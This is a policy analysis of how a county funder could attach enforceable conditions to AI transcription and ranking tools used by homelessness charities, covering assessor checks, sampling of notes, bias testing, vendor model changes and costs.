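A check before funding or launch is only as good as the evidence the funder asks to see. Every recipient of federal money already has to sign an assurance, and many health facilities had to do nothing more. New York State's rent relief contract required security tests before launch, but nobody asked for the results. A funder also has to keep checking after it approves a provider. Kalev and Dobbin found that Black women's share of management tended to fall once a company became a contractor. They suggest that employers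 may recruit harder before applying for a government contract and relax after winning it.

The gate also needs enough assessors. The Defense Department had about 800 companies for every outside assessor when it suspended its plan, while HEW had at most a few dozen hospitals for every volunteer. HEW could rely on volunteers because a segregated ward is easy to recognise. Testing a ranking tool for bias would take far more skill, so a funder that wanted a gate for AI would have to start with a check that its own staff could learn.

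The best evidence for retesting comes from British website monitoring. About a third of sites were acceptable 12 weeks after their owners received a list of faults, and 70% were by the end, after GDS had kept writing to them. There was no similar group of sites that received no list, so it is unclear how much of the improvement GDS caused. Not all of these gains lasted. When GDS returned to 47 sites from an earlier round, 44 still had faults. The Gujarat reform also included random re-checks, but the researchers introduced them together with the new way of choosing and paying auditors, so the experiment can't isolate their effect.

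Publishing results has a weaker record. American federal agencies kept scoring poorly on accessibility after GSA began publishing their results, and inviting more Indonesian residents to meetings about road spending made little difference on average. The Reagan administration's theory of deregulation also relied on publicity. The government would set general goals, tell the public how firms performed, and leave customers and workers to go elsewhere. Reviews begun under that policy achieved less than earlier ones, although the government had weakened several things at once. Publicity works only when people can act on it, and people waiting for a place in a shelter rarely have another shelter to choose.

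Help with costs has the least evidence behind it. Government Digital Service's *How organisations respond to accessibility monitoring* (2023) describes how British testers gave advice along with their list of faults, but nobody has separated the effect of the advice from that of the second test. In the United States, GAO found that the office that reviewed contractors cut advisory activities such as seminars by 30% after 2012, and outreach to community groups and job fairs by more than 80% in two years. In 2015 close to 85% of the workplaces the office reviewed failed to send their equal employment plan within the 30 days allowed. The cuts may not have caused the delays, but many contractors told GAO that they were uncomfortable asking the office for help and paid outside firms instead. Providers may be reluctant to take advice from a body that can also punish them.

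Payments can also encourage the wrong work. After Medicare and Medicaid paid health providers extra to adopt certain record systems, many analysed only those systems. In the earlier cost model, paying a charity's actual testing costs once someone has seen the test gives it a better reason to do the work than a larger grant does. None of the eight regimes tried this, so the recommendation rests on the model alone.

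### The burden on small providers

The main objection to demanding checks is that they drive out small providers, or fall hardest on those least able to cope. Testing software costs much the same whatever the size of the grant. If a proper test of a ranking tool costs $25,000, it takes 5% of our charity's $500,000 grant and half of a smaller shelter's $50,000 grant. Part 200 lets a charity that has not negotiated its own overhead rate add up to 15% to most of its direct costs. On a $500,000 grant that yields at most about $65,000, and one test would use nearly two-fifths of this money, which also has to pay for accounting, insurance and the director's time.

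Hospitals with weaker finances were less likely to test their predictive models, and cities pointed to the cost of repairs as the web accessibility deadline approached. Officials tend to excuse small organisations. The Single Audit exempts those that spend little federal award money. Britain's first round of website tests concentrated on larger bodies, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps 2020-2021* (2021).

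Complaints about cost can combine the cost of meeting a duty with the cost of checking compliance. For defence contractors, the outside assessment would have added much less than the security work itself already cost. When a provider says it can't afford an inspection, its bigger problem may be that it hasn't done the work the inspector would look for.

A funder can pay for compliance checks itself. Suppose a county funds 100 charities like ours, and an outside expert needs 30 hours at $100 an hour to tell a genuine test from a sham. Checking a random half of the charities each year would cost $150,000. Small providers already pay for paper compliance. If all 100 charities instead bought the $2,000 consultant's report from the earlier example, which nobody uses, they would spend $200,000 in total.

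Checking fewer charities would be cheaper but would need a harsher penalty. If the county in the earlier example checked half of them, it could make real testing worthwhile by withholding $50,000. If it checked only one in five, as often as the Gujarat researchers re-checked their auditors' readings, it would have to withhold more than $115,000, even if the expert always recognised a sham and the county always acted on it. A small charity could more easily survive the smaller penalty, even with more frequent checks.

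That leaves the $25,000 for the test, which the funder can reimburse, or reduce by paying for one test of a tool that several charities use. Some small providers would leave anyway, and the evidence doesn't show how many. The 214 Southern hospitals that turned down Medicare wanted to stay segregated, so they are a poor guide to what a well-meaning charity would do if it couldn't find an expert. Exempting small providers would keep them in the programme, but a person ranked by a faulty tool at a ten-bed shelter loses as much as one at a large shelter, and the fault is less likely to be found.

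## A worked AI condition for a funded service

Our charity's two tools are typical of the field. Homeless Link's *An introduction to AI*, a guide for English homelessness organisations, describes both note-taking software and the use of AI to allocate help. Note-taking, transcription and translation were the most common uses in *AI in local government* (2026), a review of 101 council projects. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) counts 85 councils that used one transcription tool in 2025. A county that wants to govern such tools can borrow design features from older funding conditions, but the differences between AI and the hospital wards and web pages those conditions covered affect every clause.

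### What AI changes

When a vendor replaces the model behind an AI tool, the new model may treat clients differently. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 real care assessments from a London council and made a copy of each with the person's sex swapped. Several language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference came from the model. Meta's Llama 3 treated men and women alike. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But a vendor that switched from Llama 3 to Gemma would have introduced a bias that tests of Llama 3 could not reveal.

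The charity usually cannot inspect the model and may not know whose it is. LSE's summary of Rickman's study, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, notes that it is unclear which models councils use. Parker, of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, adds that buyers have no detailed information on how the tools compare for accuracy or bias. The vendor may not be able to help. Will reports that when GSA consulted on its AI clause, a coalition of contractors said that companies using someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality or stop the model's owner from having people read the content. In our example, that content would be recordings of homeless people talking about their lives.

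Staff also use AI that nobody at their organisation chose. Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports a spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers, in which 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without it. Focus groups for the same research gave examples of personal information being entered into public chatbots. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice* (Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63.5% of 1,179 American social workers surveyed used AI in their jobs. OpenAI products such as ChatGPT were more common than products made for human services (44.7% against 11.9%), and 42.1% of those who answered had no say in their workplace's decisions about AI. Among British charities, 79% routinely use AI and 44% do nothing to manage its risks, according to Civil Society's *Trust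 issues rise as charities’ AI adoption continues* (2026). People interested in AI may be more likely to answer such surveys, so the true rates could be lower. Even so, a funder that asked only about purchased software would miss a lot of the AI that staff use.

Nobody has settled how to use AI transcription tools carefully in social care. CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* is the transcript of a Scottish webinar in which Oliver Bruff of the Ada Lovelace Institute describes 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who use the tools. Some spent two minutes reading an AI-written note before filing it, while others checked every line and saved no time. Some councils had banned the tools in statutory work, and some police forces had banned them from meetings with social workers and children. Website testers could work from the WCAG criteria, but a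 county writing a rule about AI-written notes has to choose its own standard.

Some of the harm is invisible in any single case. One social worker told the researchers that the tool had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the meeting, but the social worker noticed and deleted the passage. The same person could not have noticed that Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often in summaries about men, because each summary of a woman's needs might look reasonable by itself. Rickman found this tendency only by comparing hundreds of records.

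### The condition, clause by clause

Suppose the county wrote the following six clauses into its agreement with the charity. The charity could meet any of them only on paper, so each needs its own check.

> The charity will keep an up-to-date register of every AI tool that staff use in the funded service, including free ones, and will name a person with the authority to stop the use of each.

The paper version lists the two products that the charity pays for and leaves out the chatbot on a caseworker's phone. A search of invoices would not find it, so an assessor should talk privately to staff chosen at random. If three of the charity's 12 staff used chatbots on their own initiative, talking to four people would give the assessor about a 75% chance of reaching at least one of them. Staff will be honest only if it is safe, so the county should promise not to penalise a charity for adding a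 tool late, and save its penalties for tools that the charity hides. The register has to stay open to new entries during the award because, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, grant winners are likely to buy AI whatever their proposals said.

> Before the ranking tool affects anyone, the charity will run it twice on past cases that the county selects, and will send the county the results for each group of clients.

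Running the tool twice on the same cases shows whether its results are consistent. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) had two language models rank households that had sought help with homelessness in St Louis. Two runs by the same model on the same households scored between 0.03 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The researchers used small models from 2024 so that confidential records never left their own computers, and current models may be more consistent. Software that applies a fixed formula would pass this test easily.

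If the tool works by comparing people in pairs, 30 cases are enough to check for loops as well, in which the tool puts A above B, B above C and C above A. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) counted the loops in all 435 possible comparisons among 30 cases. The more loops there are, the more a person's place depends on how the software breaks them. The model with the fewest loops was never the most repeatable, so the charity would need to check for both loops and repeatability. Neither check can detect a tool that is biased in the same way every time.

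To find that kind of bias, the charity has to compare the ranking with something outside the tool. The obvious choice, past assessment scores, can be biased too. Many American communities have ranked homeless people by their score on a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT. According to *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025), White clients in Los Angeles tended to score higher on it than other clients, so a tool that matched the old scores perfectly would copy the bias. A better comparison is who was sleeping outside or in hospital a year later. Housing improves those outcomes, so this comparison works best among people who did not get a place. Caseworkers could also rank the same cases without seeing the tool's order.

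To meet the condition, the charity could send the vendor's report on clients in another state. The county can detect this by choosing the case numbers itself, rerunning the tool on ten of those cases, and comparing the scores with those the charity reported.

> Before a note enters a client's file, the caseworker who held the meeting will read it in full and play back the recording wherever the note mentions health, violence, drugs, self-harm, children or income. Staff will log each correction and each place they offer out of the tool's order, with the reason.

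This duty is narrower than the condition suggested earlier, which required caseworkers to compare every note with the recording. Done literally, that comparison would take as long as the meeting, and caseworkers would soon stop doing it. But a caseworker who plays back only what the note mentions can miss what it left out. The main protection against omissions is reading the note soon after the meeting, while the caseworker still remembers it well.

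Clients care whether this check happens. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) gave English carers one of three accounts each of a care assessment. Meers explained in the CELCIS webinar that the carers' ratings were much lower when the account did not mention anyone checking the AI's summary. When a social worker had checked it, the process scored higher than handwritten notes on some measures, such as transparency, and lower on others, such as privacy.

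A charity that complied only on paper would have a log with many approvals and hardly any corrections. That alone should make the county suspicious, since even the most enthusiastic social workers in Bruff's interviews had seen errors. But the county shouldn't set a target for corrections, because staff could meet it by making trivial edits. It would be better to have an actor play the client in a few practice meetings and add one false statement to each draft before the caseworker sees it, since caseworkers who read their notes will usually find it.

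> The charity will use only vendors that agree in writing to give notice before they change a model, and will repeat the tests before relying on the new version.

On paper, the check is an annual letter from the vendor saying that it has made no significant changes. To test this, the county can keep 20 practice recordings with a list of the facts in each, and run them through the notes tool every three months. A language model may word the same note differently each time, so the county should compare the number of errors rather than the text. A sudden rise in errors would suggest that the tool had changed, even if the vendor reported no changes.

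A county negotiating for 100 charities would be more likely than a single charity to get vendors to accept this clause. It could also choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The county or a contractor could then decide when to change versions.

> Before an interview, staff will tell the client which AI tools the charity uses. A client may refuse to be recorded, may see the note, and may ask a named person to reconsider a note or a ranking. The charity will reply within ten working days, and the client may then go to the county.

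The right to refuse matters because some people find recording distressing. Social workers told Bruff's team about children who had bad memories of police interviews, and said they would not use the tools with people who have paranoia.

A charity could technically satisfy this clause by putting a poster in the hallway and reporting each year that it had received no complaints. So the assessor could ask ten shelter residents whether anyone had told them about the tools, and have a volunteer submit a request to see how long the reply takes, much as New York's auditors tested the city's helpline.

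> The county will hold back $50,000 of the $500,000 grant until an assessor it has chosen and paid confirms that the charity did the tests, fixed or stopped using any tool that failed, and reviews its notes.

The payment depends on doing the work and acting on the result, not on getting a good score. If a charity found that its ranking tool was biased, told the county and went back to ranking by hand, it would get the full $50,000.

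The charity could prepare for the assessor's visit and relax afterwards, so the assessor should sample notes from the whole year and check the software's logs for months when nobody expected a visit. Under Part 200, the county would normally have to justify withholding money from each charity, for example because the charity uses an untested ranking tool, or else use its own money for that part.

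### What a sample of 59 notes can show

If 5% of the notes that caseworkers approve contain a serious error, the chance that 59 notes picked at random are all sound is 0.95^59, or about 5%. A sample of 59 therefore has about a 95% chance of containing at least one note with a serious error. The assessor should draw the sample from the software's own list. The calculation assumes there are many more than 59 notes. If only 60 people went through the ranking tool in a year, the assessor should look at all of them.

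The figure depends on the assessor recognising every error. An assessor who spots only four in five has a 91% chance of finding one. If the sample turns up nothing, the county can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5%, but it can't conclude that the notes are free of errors. If one note in 200 contained an invented reference to suicide, the sample would include an example only about a quarter of the time.

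One bad note is also weak grounds for a penalty, because a careful charity with a 1% error rate would have at least one in the sample 45% of the time. The county could instead check 93 notes and allow one error. A charity with a 5% error rate would still fail about 95% of the time, but the careful charity would fail only 24% of the time. That is still too high for an automatic penalty, so after a failure the county should check a larger sample first.

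A sample of 59 notes is too small to show modest differences between groups. If caseworkers missed errors in 5% of men's notes and 10% of women's, an evenly split sample would contain about one or two notes with missed errors for men and three for women, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The assessor would need more than 400 notes from each group for an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual statistical test.

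Rickman's method avoids part of the problem by comparing two versions of the same record. The code is public, so an assessor could adapt it. But the method can only test characteristics that can be swapped without changing the rest of the person's situation. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence, because changing the person's sex would change the situation. That is a serious gap for a shelter, where some residents are escaping violence. Race would be even harder to swap, because it shows through details such as neighbourhood and family history.

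### Who pays, and who should test

The table estimates the yearly cost of the condition for one charity in a county that funds 100 of them. All the figures are illustrative. The charity's five caseworkers each record ten meetings a week for 48 weeks and spend ten minutes reviewing each note. Staff time costs $35 an hour. The assessor charges $100 an hour and needs 40 hours to compare 59 notes with recordings of 40-minute meetings, plus 30 hours on the ranking tool.

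| | Each charity tests its own ranking tool | The county tests each tool once |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the ranking tool | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Caseworkers' review of notes | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Register, complaints and vendor notices | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Assessor | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Total | $48,100 | $28,100 |

The right-hand column covers the case where the 100 charities use a total of five different ranking tools and the county spends $100,000 testing each one thoroughly. Shared testing would be cheaper with fewer than 25 tools. If the charities all rank people through their area's shared assessment system, there is only one tool to test, and the clause on testing should bind the body that runs that system.

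The county should pay for the test and the assessor, since it needs the evidence. That would cost $12,000 per charity, or 2.4% of a $500,000 grant. The charity could reasonably pay for the time caseworkers spend reviewing notes, about an hour and 40 minutes each per week, because the tool saves it time. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council, told the webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. The saving may be much smaller elsewhere, since some social workers in Bruff's interviews saved only a few minutes at a time.

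Shared testing also pools data on small groups. Four Native American clients at each of 100 charities would give the county 400 cases to examine.

England's housing ministry is already building shared tools for councils. It spent three months with nine councils on a prototype that drafts housing plans for homeless people from recorded interviews, and evaluated its accuracy, bias and accessibility (MHCLG Digital, *Cutting admin, not corners*, 2026). The ministry now plans to offer its transcription tool, Local Transcribe, to homelessness teams. About 1,000 users in at least 12 councils should have the tool by the end of the financial year, with wider enrolment from spring 2027 at the earliest (MHCLG Digital, *Building Local Transcribe for local government*, 2026). The ministry is also preparing a standard template that councils can use to assess any AI tool (MHCLG Digital, *From engagement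 to delivery*, 2026).

Councils seem to want this kind of help. In a pilot of Minute, a similar government tool, 41% favoured central government hosting and none preferred a commercial host, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. But the ministry's account of its prototype gives no error rates, and an organisation that builds a tool is poorly placed to judge it, for the same reason that polluting plants should not choose their auditors. Parker proposes a separate What Works Centre for public sector AI, which would assess tools in practice and publish guidance. A charity working under a council contract also might not get access to the ministry's tool, because the ministry's plans refer to councils.

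A list of tested tools would give small charities a safe choice and give vendors a reason to report changes, since they could lose their place on it if they didn't. The list would have to name the tested version and expire when the vendor replaced it. It would also lead many charities to use the same few products, so a fault the testers missed would affect clients across the county. A central test can't show whether caseworkers read their notes, so the assessor's visits stay in the right-hand column.

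### When another rule would work better

A ban suits a tool that can do serious harm and that nobody available can test. If the county had no competent assessor, it could ban charities from letting software set the order of the housing list but still allow the notes tool. It could enforce this fairly easily because the list is a formal record and staff would have to explain how they made it.

A ban on chatbots would be much harder to enforce. *No one is talking to Practice Educators about Generative Artificial Intelligence* found that a few practice educators, who train social work students on placement, were trying out AI tools alone and often covertly. None of the participants knew of any AI policy at their employer. A ban would give staff who use AI covertly another reason to hide it. The county would do better to supply one approved tool and forbid staff to put clients' details into any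 other.

When the main danger comes from the product itself, a purchasing rule is simpler than the full condition. The county could refuse to pay for any ranking or transcription software that was not on the tested list, and check invoices. The rule would not cover free tools, or software that the charity bought with other money, which is how housing authorities could get round HUD's ban on facial recognition. It would also not prevent careless use of a good product.

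Many uses of AI need no condition. In Borah and colleagues' survey, the most common use was for correspondence and reports. A clause that covered every thank-you letter would fill the register with trivial entries and make the important ones hard to find. The county should also drop any clause it can't afford to check, because charities would spend money on the paperwork and clients would believe they had a protection that might not exist.

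The county should first find out how good notes were before the AI tool was introduced. Parker suggests that AI notes, used responsibly, may be at least as good as those of an overstretched social worker. The assessor could compare a sample of handwritten notes with recordings of the same meetings. If the handwritten notes contain as many serious errors as the AI's, the review duty should apply to both, because a condition on AI alone would push charities back to a slower method that is no safer.
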